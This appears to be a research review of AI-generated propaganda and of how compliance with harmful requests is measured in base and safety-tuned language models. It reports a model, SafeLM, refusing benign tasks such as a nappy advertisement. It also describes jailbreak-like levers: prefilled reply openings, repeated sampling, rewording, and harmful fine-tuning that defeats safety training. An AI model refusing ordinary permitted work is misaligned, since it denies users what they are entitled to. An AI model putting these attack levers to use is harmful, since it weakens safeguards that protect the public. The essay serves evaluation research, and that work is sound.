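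The argument holds best when the defender knows which model the attacker uses. The detector that reached 92% accuracy started from an earlier checkpoint of the generator and was trained on 5,000 of the generator's articles. With 256 or fewer such articles and nothing else, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover raised it to about 78%. However, Grover also recognised news written by the full-sized GPT-2 with 96% accuracy. These detectors look for traces of machine writing and do not check whether a story is true, so they would also flag an honest article that a journalist had drafted with the same model.

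### Whether readers believe it or change their minds

People may find a text believable without being persuaded by it. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), Kreps, McCain and Brundage tested for both effects with three of the four sizes of GPT-2. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. For each model size, about 500 people read either the original or one of the generated versions.

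The researchers filtered the stories heavily. Their *Appendix* (2020) explains that they wanted to imitate a propagandist with time and good English, so they discarded stories with bad grammar, factual errors or abrupt changes of subject. One discarded story changed subject from North Korea to Easter cakes. One story that respondents read still refers to a congressional committee that doesn't exist.

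Solaiman and colleagues report that respondents rated selected stories from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 credible about 66% of the time, and stories from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article. On a separate credibility score out of 10, the three sizes received 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI took the small gain between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. Miles Brundage, one of the experiment's three authors, worked for OpenAI at the time.

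Reading the stories did little to change people's views on foreign policy. This is not very surprising, because GPT-2 was continuing a news report rather than arguing for anything, and the questions concerned broad attitudes, such as whether North Korea's nuclear weapons are a critical threat.

Later experiments used the larger GPT-3 and texts written to persuade. For the CSET report *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on six tasks from disinformation campaigns. It could write many short posts on a given theme with little human help. For messages aimed at particular groups or meant to change opinions, the researchers worked with the model and chose its best output. In a survey, Americans who saw five short GPT-3 messages against sanctions on China were twice as likely to oppose sanctions as those who had not seen the messages. Because people picked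 the messages, the result measures what a propagandist could do with GPT-3, not the effect of the model's average output.

*How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?*, by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), better separates the model's contribution from the human one. The researchers took six articles from covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. For each, they gave GPT-3 davinci, the largest base version, a sentence or two with the article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. More than 8,000 Americans took part in the preregistered study. Of those who had read nothing on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original article and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

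Even without human selection, the base model's articles had about five-sixths of the effect of the human propaganda (19.1 percentage points versus 23.0). When a fluent English speaker edited the prompts, discarded weak articles or did both, GPT-3's text was as persuasive as the originals or, in some conditions, more persuasive.

The difference from the GPT-2 experiment is probably due as much to the question as to the model. Goldstein and colleagues asked about a specific claim immediately after people had read an article arguing for it. Such an answer is much easier to change than a settled view of North Korea, and a survey can't show whether the change would last a week. Respondents had also agreed to read the article, whereas real propagandists first have to get someone's attention.

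### Campaigns since then

The early warnings about volume have proved correct. In *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (2025), Dolan describes research on a Russian-backed propaganda site that published much more after it adopted AI, and readers found its articles no less credible or persuasive. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns affect public opinion.

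The most detailed recent account is OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on October 8, 2026. The company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran, that had used a safety-tuned assistant for covert political campaigns.

The Russian group mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran a fake research centre there with local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. These employees seem to have written much of the centre's material themselves, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread far enough to draw official denials. But such fakes were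 a minority of the workload, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

One of the Russian schemes had the widest reach of any campaign OpenAI has found. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. Their reports are not fully reliable, since OpenAI found that they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused, but a Peruvian outlet reported that at least one event took place. After a Polish report about it, a member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entry. The scheme relied on a false identity and a well-chosen historical grievance, so a large volume of text would have added little.

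The Iranian group came closer to what researchers had feared in 2019. It invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the group authentic-sounding language that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to produce a few years ago. The group also generated batches of social media comments. This sort of cheap mass production had worried researchers most, but the comments attracted few likes, views or replies.

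Other recent campaigns have had similar trouble finding an audience. Researchers often grade reach on the six-level Breakout Scale. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian operation was rated five, a first for OpenAI. CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that a campaign built around an index that praised Russia got a low three. Two campaigns from China got a one and a two. One of them attacked American data centres, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that it had meaningfully spread beyond its own accounts. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI is not neutral about data centres, since it wants to build them.

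OpenAI said the October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. On this evidence, the early researchers were right that models could write convincing propaganda, but too quick to assume that writing it was the main obstacle. Operators have still found it harder to reach an audience and give it a reason to care.

Safety tuning evidently did not prevent any of this. Polishing an article or drafting a pitch to an editor is an ordinary task, and the request usually doesn't show that the journalist is invented. A tuned assistant is also easier to direct than a base model, so using a base model seems to give a propagandist little extra ability.

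Running a base model on one's own machines does offer privacy. OpenAI could read the operators' reports and ban their accounts because the model ran on OpenAI's computers, and Linvill said that using AI had helped to get the Russians caught. Nobody could have monitored a locally run base model this way, so company reports like OpenAI's leave out campaigns that use one.

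## Measuring compliance in models that do not follow instructions

GPT-2 and GPT-3 only had to continue a text to write propaganda. A compliance test measures whether a model follows harmful requests, but base models aren't trained to follow requests. The evaluator sends a harmful request and counts the replies that attempt the task, usually assuming that every other reply is a refusal. This works fairly well for chat assistants. A base model often neither attempts the task nor refuses, so its compliance rate depends on how the evaluator scores such replies.

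In most published figures, base models comply more often than their tuned versions, but one recent comparison found the opposite. Two studies of the same pair of models also report compliance rates for the tuned model that differ by more than 50 percentage points.

### Replies that are neither answers nor refusals

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, say that a base model given a request directly tends to repeat the question, add more questions, give background on the subject, or answer in a form that few people would want. Sometimes it writes "I don't know".

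*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies how well safety training survives changes to a model. The team hand-sorted ten of each model's replies to harmful requests. The table gives their counts for the unaltered models. "Answered" includes replies that extended the request before answering it.

| Model | Answered | Only continued the request | Refused | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
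| Llama 3 1B, base | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3 1B, tuned | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3 4B, tuned | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

One reply from the Llama 3 8B base model is in none of these columns, probably because it was empty.

If every reply except a refusal counts as compliance, the Llama 3 8B base model scores 100% and its tuned version 70%. If only answers count, they score 30% and 70%, which reverses the ranking. Ten replies are far too few to estimate a rate, and Hossain and colleagues counted safe answers as well as harmful ones. But the sample does show that replies that are neither refusals nor answers can be the majority. The problem isn't confined to base models, since half of the tuned Qwen3 model's replies were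 incoherent.

### Errors in scoring refusals

The cheapest way to score replies is to search them for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every reply without one as compliance. Let a be the share of replies that attempt the task, r the share that refuse and o the share that do neither, so that a + r + o = 1. The measured compliance rate is then

C = 1 − s·r − f·(a + o)

where s is the share of real refusals that contain a listed phrase, and f is the share of other replies that contain one by accident. For a chat assistant, o is usually close to zero, so a good list of phrases makes C close to a. For a base model, C is closer to a + o, which counts rambling as compliance.

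The list may also miss many refusals. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared two automatic methods with hand labels for replies to 50 harmful requests. Phrase matching recognised every reply that complied but only 36% of the refusals. Its overall accuracy was 68%, midway between those two figures, so half the replies must have been refusals. Phrase matching would therefore have reported 82% compliance, compared with 50% by hand labelling. A safety classifier built on Llama recognised 84% of the refusals and 88% of the other replies. Its errors nearly cancelled out, giving a compliance rate of 52%.

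Phrase matching did much better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which used 450 prompts from XSTest, a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. Phrase matching matched the human consensus on 90% of replies, and WildGuard, a model trained to judge such exchanges, matched it on 96.3%. On the full set of replies, WildGuard matched the majority vote of three annotators 89.5% of the time. The difficult replies asked for clarification, or stated a limitation and then gave partial help.

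False alarms are a particular risk with base models. The list of refusal phrases in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I do not" and "I don't", which is tolerable there because human reviewers check the results. A base model may write these words as a character in a story or someone posting on a forum, and even "I don't know" would count as a refusal.

To reduce false alarms, evaluators often search only the start of each reply for refusal phrases. *INSEP* (2026) describes a search for 23 phrases in the first 150 characters. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, searched the first 250, because a phrase like "I won't" later in a reply is usually part of the text the model is writing rather than a refusal. Searching only the start suits an assistant, which normally refuses at once, but it will miss the refusal if a base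 model repeats a long request first.

A language model can judge replies more flexibly, but someone still has to decide how it should treat borderline cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gave a judge model written criteria and had it label 7,376 replies. A disclaimer followed by the requested content counted as compliance. A reply that stayed on topic but left out the actionable specifics counted as a refusal. The second rule is reasonable for an assistant that deliberately gives a sanitised answer. But under the same rule, a base model's vague rambling would also count as a refusal, whereas phrase matching would count it as compliance.

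Checks of a classifier's accuracy on tuned models may not carry over to base models either. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) compared WildGuard's labels with human labels on 120 replies from instruction-tuned models and found 91.7% agreement. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard labelled compliance as refusal, so it slightly understated compliance. It may make different errors on base-model output, such as a page of invented exam questions.

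### Prompt format, examples and sampling

The evaluator has to choose a prompt format before scoring any outputs. Chat models are trained with special markers around the user's message, which a base model may never have seen. Wang and colleagues put the plain labels "Query:" and "Answer:" around each request, which makes the model more likely to continue with an answer.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a test for base models in which researchers rewrote harmful requests as unfinished text for the model to complete. An ordinary base model with 1.7 billion parameters produced harmful completions 44% of the time, and a version pretrained with added safety material did so 11% of the time. These rates can be compared fairly because both models took the same test. After instruction tuning that included safety examples, both models had rates near zero, but the researchers measured those rates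 with ordinary requests from standard safety tests. The fall from 44% to almost nothing therefore reflects both the tuning and the change of test.

*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) reports that even small changes in wording significantly changed how often tuned models produced inappropriate content.

Few-shot examples also affect the measured compliance rate, so the rate reflects both the model and the examples. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) used five examples and a sentence introducing the task in its tests of cybersecurity knowledge. For multiple-choice questions, examples mainly show the expected form of the answer, but with harmful requests they can also affect whether the model answers at all. Wang and colleagues found that examples of a well-behaved assistant made base models much more evasive.

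The number of attempts also has a large effect. Messenger took one reply per request, choosing the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding). Klerings and colleagues sampled ten replies and counted a success if at least one was compliant and harmful. This raises the rate, just as taking the worst of 25 continuations raises toxicity scores. If each reply has an independent 5% chance of complying, the chance that at least one of ten complies is about 40%. A base model that usually rambles but occasionally answers could therefore score high with ten attempts and zero with one. In a small Gemma 2 model, rewording the requests raised the measured success rate by up to 60 percentage points with ten attempts, but by only 24 with one greedy reply.

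Base models also tend to repeat themselves when they always choose the most likely token, and a length limit can make this worse. Messenger stopped each reply after 256 tokens, so a model that uses most of them restating the request may never reach an answer.

### The five-aspect score

Wang and colleagues recognised that counting refusals is of little use for assessing base models, which rarely refuse but often give poor answers. They collected 240 harmful requests, 30 in each of eight categories, including fraud, malware and privacy violations. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 on five aspects, and they used the average to measure risk. The table gives the scores for the base version of Llama 2 70B when it received the request alone and when the prompt began with examples of a well-behaved assistant.

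| Aspect | What earns a high score | Asked directly | With well-behaved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Doing what the user asked | 3.55 | 1.22 |
| Clarity | Being concise and well organised | 4.01 | 4.99 |
| Factuality | Being accurate | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Depth | Supporting claims with evidence or reasons | 2.21 | 3.77 |
| Detail | Giving technical detail | 2.02 | 1.49 |
| Average | | 3.13 | 3.29 |

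With the examples, the model almost stopped doing what users asked. Its average relevance score was close to 1, the score for a reply that is off topic or a refusal. Yet its "risk" score rose from 3.13 to 3.29, because relevance and detail fell by a combined 2.86 points while clarity, factuality and depth rose by a combined 3.67. A polite refusal can score well on clarity and factuality because it is concise and contains nothing false, and it can also score well on depth if it explains why the request is harmful.

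In all five base models in the experiment, the well-behaved examples lowered relevance and raised the average score. For Baichuan2 7B, a Chinese model, the average rose from 2.24 with direct requests to 3.29 with the examples. A refusal that is perfectly clear and accurate but gives no reasons or technical detail would score 1, 5, 5, 1 and 1, an average of 2.6. It would therefore count as riskier than Baichuan2's typical reply to a direct request.

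The problem is that the average lets good marks on one aspect make up for a failure on another. A reply that ignores the request is no help to a malicious user, however clear it is. One remedy would be to multiply by relevance:

R = ((relevance − 1) / 4) × (mean of the other four scores)

A refusal then scores zero. Applying the formula to the averages in the table gives 1.93 for the direct requests and 0.21 with the well-behaved examples. These figures are approximate because the calculation should use each reply's own scores, but the order is now sensible.

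Wang and colleagues revised the GPT-4 judge's instructions until people approved of 87.5% of its explanations. This is evidence that GPT-4 applied the five definitions reasonably well, but it doesn't justify averaging the five scores. The averaging doesn't undermine the paper's main finding, that people can lead base models to answer harmful requests without further training, because relevance was also high in those tests.

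### Base and tuned versions compared

Three projects from 2026 provide figures for matched pairs. In the first five rows of this table, a higher figure means fewer refusals. The last row is an average score on StrongREJECT, which also accounts for how specific and convincing an answer is.

| Pair | Test | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 requests, compliance | 88% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 requests, compliance | 75% | 57% |
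| Llama 3.1 8B | 200 requests, not refused | 52.5% | 4% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 200 requests, not refused | 70.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 200 requests, not refused | 2.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | StrongREJECT score, 0 to 1 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

The first two rows come from Messenger's paper on detecting altered safety training from a network's internal activity, which used compliance only to check the detector. Each model gave one reply to each of 20 requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. Scoring each reply as 0 or 1 can't produce a rate of 88% from 20 replies. The figures fit a scheme in which a partial answer counts as half, so the 3B base model probably scored 17.5 out of 20 and its tuned version 6.

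With so few requests, only the difference between the 3B models is clear. If we treat the replies as independent, a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from 33 to 82 percentage points. For the 8B pair it runs from −11 to 46, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

Messenger's scoring also tends to raise the base models' compliance rate, because it counts a rambling reply without a refusal phrase as compliance. Messenger used each model's chat format "where available", and base models usually have none, so the two models in a pair probably received the requests in different formats.

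The scoring may also have inflated the tuned models' rates. Messenger reports a compliance rate of 15% for the tuned Gemma 2 2B. Klerings and colleagues gave the same model all 100 JailbreakBench requests in their original wording, and WildGuard classified every response as a refusal. WildGuard tends to overcount refusals, so the true compliance rate may be between 0% and 15%.

The next three rows of the table come from *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), in which Peng, Rong and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests directly to each model. This is the largest of the matched comparisons, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points for the Llama base model. In the Llama and Ministral pairs, the tuned models refused far more often than the base models. The Qwen base model already refused 97.5% of requests, which Peng and colleagues think may reflect safety material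 in its pretraining data.

Both projects tested Llama 3.1 8B. Messenger found that the tuned version complied with 57% of requests, while Peng and colleagues found that it failed to refuse only 4%. This difference is larger than the gap between base and tuned models in either project. The requests came from different collections, and some of Messenger's may have been milder, but missed refusals could also explain part of the difference.

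Peng and colleagues report how often the models refused, but not how often they answered. The 52.5% of requests that the Llama base model didn't refuse may include many that it repeated or continued instead of answering. We can therefore conclude that tuning made the Llama and Ministral models refuse more, but not that their base versions gave usable harmful answers to half or more of the requests.

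In the last row, the base Mistral model scored about half as high as the tuned one on a measure that gives credit for the quality of an answer. Hossain and colleagues think this is probably because the base model follows instructions poorly, and four of its ten hand-sorted replies were incoherent. The tuned version also seems to have had little effective training in refusal, since a Mistral 7B Instruct model complied with 95% of Messenger's requests. Like InstructGPT, the tuned version is closer to a helpful-only model than to a cautious assistant.

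### A fair protocol

A fair test compares the base, helpful-only and safety-tuned versions of one model on several hundred requests. When the compliance rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 requests, 7 with 200 and 5 with 400.

Each harmful request should have a harmless counterpart on a related subject, to show whether the model can answer that kind of request at all. JailbreakBench includes 100 such harmless requests. If h is the share of harmful requests that the model answers and b the share of harmless ones, the ratio h/b separates reluctance from inability. A base model that answers 30% of the harmful requests and 33% of the harmless ones has a ratio of 0.91, so it is hardly more reluctant to answer harmful requests than harmless ones. A tuned model that answers 5% of the harmful requests and 95% of the harmless ones has a ratio of 0.05. If a base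 model answers nothing in either set, the ratio is undefined and the test cannot show whether the model is willing to answer harmful requests.

Evaluators should give every model the requests in both a plain format shared by all models and the format that suits it best. Any worked examples should be the same for all models and cover harmless subjects, so that they show how to answer without suggesting whether to comply. For each request, evaluators should sample several replies with the same settings and length limit, and report both the average success rate and the chance of at least one success.

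*INSEP* offers a good starting point for scoring. A judge separately assesses whether each reply refuses, whether it is coherent, and whether it directly attempts the request. A different classifier scores harm. An incoherent reply then counts as neither compliance nor refusal, and the evaluator can publish how many replies fell into each group. People should also label a random sample of replies from every model, including the base model, since a judge that is accurate on polite refusals may be much less accurate on text that breaks off in the middle of a forum thread.

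## Why many base models already refuse some requests

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that base models also refuse some harmful requests. Researchers had commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only during tuning, since a model that has only learned to continue text has no obvious reason to refuse. They tested the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

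The researchers warn against giving the exact rates much weight. They took one reply per request and identified refusals by matching phrases, which can miss many of them. The prompt format also affected the results. Qwen's base model worked with the chat format of its tuned version, but Gemma's mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense until the researchers changed the format slightly.

Later tests on other base models found a wide range of refusal rates. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used harmful questions from the BeaverTails collection. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) used the unsafe prompts from XSTest. The figure for Pythia, an older open model family, comes from a follow-up comment under the post by Kissane and colleagues.

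| Base model | Requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Follow-up comment, set not named | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | BeaverTails | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BeaverTails | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | BeaverTails | 48% |
| LLaMA 1 7B | JailbreakBench | About half |
| Olmo 3 7B | XSTest, unsafe prompts | 56% |

Refusal rates can differ between studies even for the same model. Hossain and colleagues sorted ten replies from the Llama 3 8B base model by hand and found no refusals. If the model's true refusal rate on those requests were 48%, ten replies without a refusal would occur about once in 700 tries (0.52¹⁰), so differences in the two teams' requests, formats or scoring must have affected the results.

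### Declining on principle or claiming not to understand

A search for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" counts two kinds of reply together, because either kind can begin with such a phrase. In one, the model declines because the request is harmful. In the other, which Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", the model claims that it doesn't understand or can't help.

Refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models often resembled a chat assistant's. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. When the researchers strengthened the refusal signal inside the LLaMA base model, its output often said it was confused or unable to answer, and Pythia's sometimes did the same.

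Only a refusal on principle is good evidence that a model connects harmful requests with refusing. A refusal that claims inability could simply be accurate for a small model from 2023, and LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the instruction. The post doesn't count the two kinds of refusal separately, so the share of LLaMA 1's refusals that were on principle is unknown.

### Where the refusals could come from

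ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and people have posted its replies online since then. Later web text probably contains many chatbot refusals, which a base model trained on it can imitate. This would explain why Gemma and Qwen sound so much like assistants. Wang and colleagues also collected 1,800 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training text in which a paragraph begins like a refusal. These are possible sources of its refusals, although people also write some of those phrases.

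LLaMA 1's refusals are hard to account for with this explanation. All its web text dates from before November 2022, and its other sources, such as books and code, make up less than 10% of the mixture and are unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. Yet it refused about as often as the three models did on average. Kissane and colleagues also point to earlier work in which the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose training data ends in September 2022, refused harmful requests.

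Pythia is an even clearer case because anyone can search its training text, the Pile. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted stock assistant phrases in the training data of two model families. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens, so Pythia can't have copied its refusals from ChatGPT. The phrase is rare in Dolma, which was used to train the OLMo models, and common in the much smaller sets of example dialogues that developers use for tuning. A later release date doesn't guarantee frequent refusals either. Mistral 7B came out in 2023 and refused only 16% of the BeaverTails questions.

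Developers may also have put assistant-style text into pretraining themselves. Alibaba's report on Qwen2 mentions "high-quality multi-task instruction data" and synthetic text that earlier Qwen models generated. Commenters on the post suspected that Qwen 1.5 was trained on similar material, which would explain why its base model handled the chat format so easily. Olmo 3's mid-training mixture also includes instruction data, probably with some safety examples. This explanation is convincing for recent models, but it can't account for LLaMA 1 or Pythia.

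Another suggestion was filtering. Google removed unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data, and if a filter removes the documents in which someone answers a harmful request, refusals make up more of what remains. Suppose the training text contains R cases where a refusal follows a harmful request, C where a harmful answer follows and O where something else does. A model that matched the data would refuse with probability

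R / (R + C + O)

and, after a filter has removed a share φ of the harmful answers, with probability

R / (R + (1 − φ)C + O)

Suppose that of every 100 responses to harmful requests in the training data, 10 are refusals, 40 are harmful answers and 50 ramble or change the subject. If a model responds in the same proportions, removing 90% of the harmful answers raises its refusal rate only from 10% to about 16%, because most of the remaining responses still ramble or change the subject. A real filter may also remove refusals, because they appear in the same documents as the harmful requests.

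The experiments give little support to filtering as an explanation. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on ordinary web text and another on only the safest part of it. Harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time with the first model and 43.8% with the second. The team thinks a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They measured these rates after instruction tuning and some further training on mathematics, so the results are indirect evidence about base models.

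*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tested base models directly and found that those trained only on safe text were the least safe of four groups. The other three groups had also seen refusals and rewritten harmful text, and no group had trained on unfiltered data. The result shows that filtering alone works less well than adding refusals and rewritten text, but not whether filtering raises or lowers the refusal rate. The commenter who had proposed filtering as the main cause of base models' refusals withdrew the idea after thinking about LLaMA 1.

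The remaining possible source of these refusals is ordinary human writing. People refused one another's requests long before chatbots existed, and an assistant in a story or transcript may well decline to help with a crime. One commenter remarked that a base model would probably predict that a "henchman" is much less scrupulous than an "assistant". If so, the refusal rate should depend on which character the prompt sets up, as it did for Pythia. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, and all of them when an introductory sentence described a helpful and polite artificial intelligence assistant.

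This is suggestive, but the follow-up doesn't report how often the model refused harmless requests under the same introduction, and a model that refused everything would also score 100%. Many of the replies were incompetent refusals. Another commenter searched the Pile for such refusals and found none, so Pythia probably pieced its replies together from other text. The proper test would be to remove human refusals from a training collection and retrain a model on the rest, but nobody seems to have done this.

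Base models probably learn to refuse from both human writing and chatbot text in their training data. Even an old base model learns from human writing that assistants sometimes decline, and chatbot text, whether included accidentally or deliberately, makes the refusals more fluent and perhaps more frequent. It is unclear how much each contributes. Comparing LLaMA 1 with newer models can't answer this, because they differ in ability as well as in the date of their training data.

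### One model, many refusal rates

Wang and colleagues showed how much the start of a reply affects a base model's behaviour. They gave the Olmo 3 7B base model all 450 prompts in XSTest, of which 200 are unsafe and 250 are safe but worded like unsafe ones. In some runs the model wrote the whole reply, and in others the researchers supplied the first few tokens and the model continued. They sampled eight replies per prompt and had WildGuard label refusals and harmful content separately.

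| How the reply began | Refused, unsafe prompts | Refused, safe prompts | Harmful replies, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own choice | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| Short opening, version A | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| Short opening, version B | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| A different opening | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |
| An apology | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |

Versions A and B are almost identical, neither mentions safety, and both were used with the same model weights. Yet harmful replies rose from about three in 1,600 to about 680 in 1,600 (42.4%). WildGuard's harmful label also covers replies that only start to comply or only repeat the request, so 42.4% overstates how often the model gave a complete harmful answer.

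The arithmetic of text generation explains how this is possible. If x is the request and c an opening, the chance of a harmful reply is

P(harmful | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(harmful | x, c)

The first factor is how likely the model is to begin with c, and the second is how likely harm is after that opening. The 27.3% in the top row is an average over all the openings the model produced on its own. Tuning could change that average a lot just by making some openings more common, even if the model continued each opening as before. Wang and colleagues describe this as a difference between what a model can do and what it is likely to do.

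The model learns from its training documents what usually follows a given opening. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the researchers replaced a word that often begins worked reasoning in Olmo's mid-training data with "chicken" throughout and retrained the model. Starting a reply with "chicken" raised its accuracy from 2.4% to 37.2%. In the safety test, version A tended to make the model consider the request before answering, much like the synthetic reasoning in the mid-training data. The apology made refusals more likely, and the model refused even a harmless question about stopping a computer program.

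In the Olmo experiment, the researchers added both versions of the short opening by hand, because neither was among the model's 20 most likely openings for these prompts. The range from 0.2% to 42.4% therefore describes what the model can be led to do, not how it normally varies. The effect also differs between models. In two Qwen3 base models, an opening like version A lowered the refusal rate.

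A base model can evidently continue the same request as a cautious assistant, a willing one or a confused bystander. Its compliance rate depends on the prompt, the opening and the sampling method as well as the model.

### Teaching safety during pretraining

Some developers now deliberately include refusals in pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* describes scoring web documents from 0 to 5 for harmfulness. A language model rewrote the moderately harmful ones, keeping the facts and explaining the harm. A page about a lynching postcard, for example, became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The most harmful documents became dialogues in which an assistant politely declines a harmful request and gives a reason. The team often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations, so that the model would train on refusals from many kinds of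 speaker. It also turned the dialogues into short educational articles about ethics.

These additions reversed the harm from filtering alone. Adding the rewritten documents to the safest text lowered attack success from 43.8% to 33.6%, adding the refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the ethics articles lowered it to 20.0%. These rates were again measured after tuning and further training on mathematics. The articles produced the smallest of the three reductions, although the paper describes theirs as the largest. Marking harmful passages with a warning tag brought the rate down to about 8%. While the model writes, a program can also drop continuations in which the tag is likely to come next.

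Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, go further and add safety labels throughout the training text. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labels each one safe or unsafe. The model learns to predict these labels along with the text. After each "unsafe" label they insert the marker that normally ends a text, so the model also learns to stop after writing something harmful.

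Researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter base models on 100 billion tokens and gave them the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. The model without safety labels produced harmful completions 9.89% of the time. The rate fell to 2.92% with safety labels, and to 1.01% when the labels also included a short hint about how one segment leads to the next. Some of the improvement may come from the model stopping partway through the text, which is useful but different from refusing.

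The two projects' rates shouldn't be compared, even though both used the same collection of unfinished prompts and models of the same size. The safety-trained base model in *Safety Pretraining* scored 11%, which would make it less safe than the ordinary model of Li and colleagues. But Li and colleagues' model was trained on about a sixth as much text, from a different mixture, and the scoring may have differed too. The falls within each project are better evidence.

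Safety pretraining doesn't necessarily survive later training. When Li and colleagues followed it with ordinary tuning that contained no safety labels, one type of attack succeeded 65% of the time, about as often as it did against a model that had never seen the labels (64%). With labels in both pretraining and later tuning, the attack succeeded 7% of the time. Even then, attack success rose to 79.5% when outsiders carried out harmful fine-tuning and the developer controlled neither the training mixture nor how people ran the model, as with open weights.

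It can also make a model less useful. *Safety Pretraining* reports no loss on standard tests, but Li and colleagues found that its published model, SafeLM, refused to write an advertisement for nappies or an itinerary in Shakespearean style. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned SafeLM and an ordinary counterpart in the same way and found SafeLM clearly weaker on general knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. SafeLM averaged 27%, while an ordinary model that learned safe behaviour from SafeLM's predictions averaged 48% and kept much of its safety after further training.

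### What "base model" still means

All these models learned by predicting the next token, so they count as base models under the usual definition, but the text they are trained on has changed. When Kissane and colleagues published their results, one commenter suspected that the models had secretly been safety-tuned. Another accepted that they had only been trained to predict text, but objected to describing that text as the internet because it included synthetic data and private instruction examples. The second objection is more useful, because a model trained on millions of words of an assistant declining harmful requests has had some training as an assistant, whatever its developer calls the stage.

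Shang and colleagues use the term "native safety" for safety that a model acquires in pretraining and largely keeps through later fine-tuning. The refusals of Gemma 2 or Qwen 1.5 may not meet that definition, since nobody planned them and they may not last through fine-tuning. But both kinds of safety affect any comparison between a base model and its tuned version. For example, the Qwen3.5 base model that Peng and colleagues tested refused only 2.5 percentage points less often than its tuned version. That gap measures only what the last stage of training added, so it could greatly understate the effect of safety training as a whole if much of that training took place earlier.

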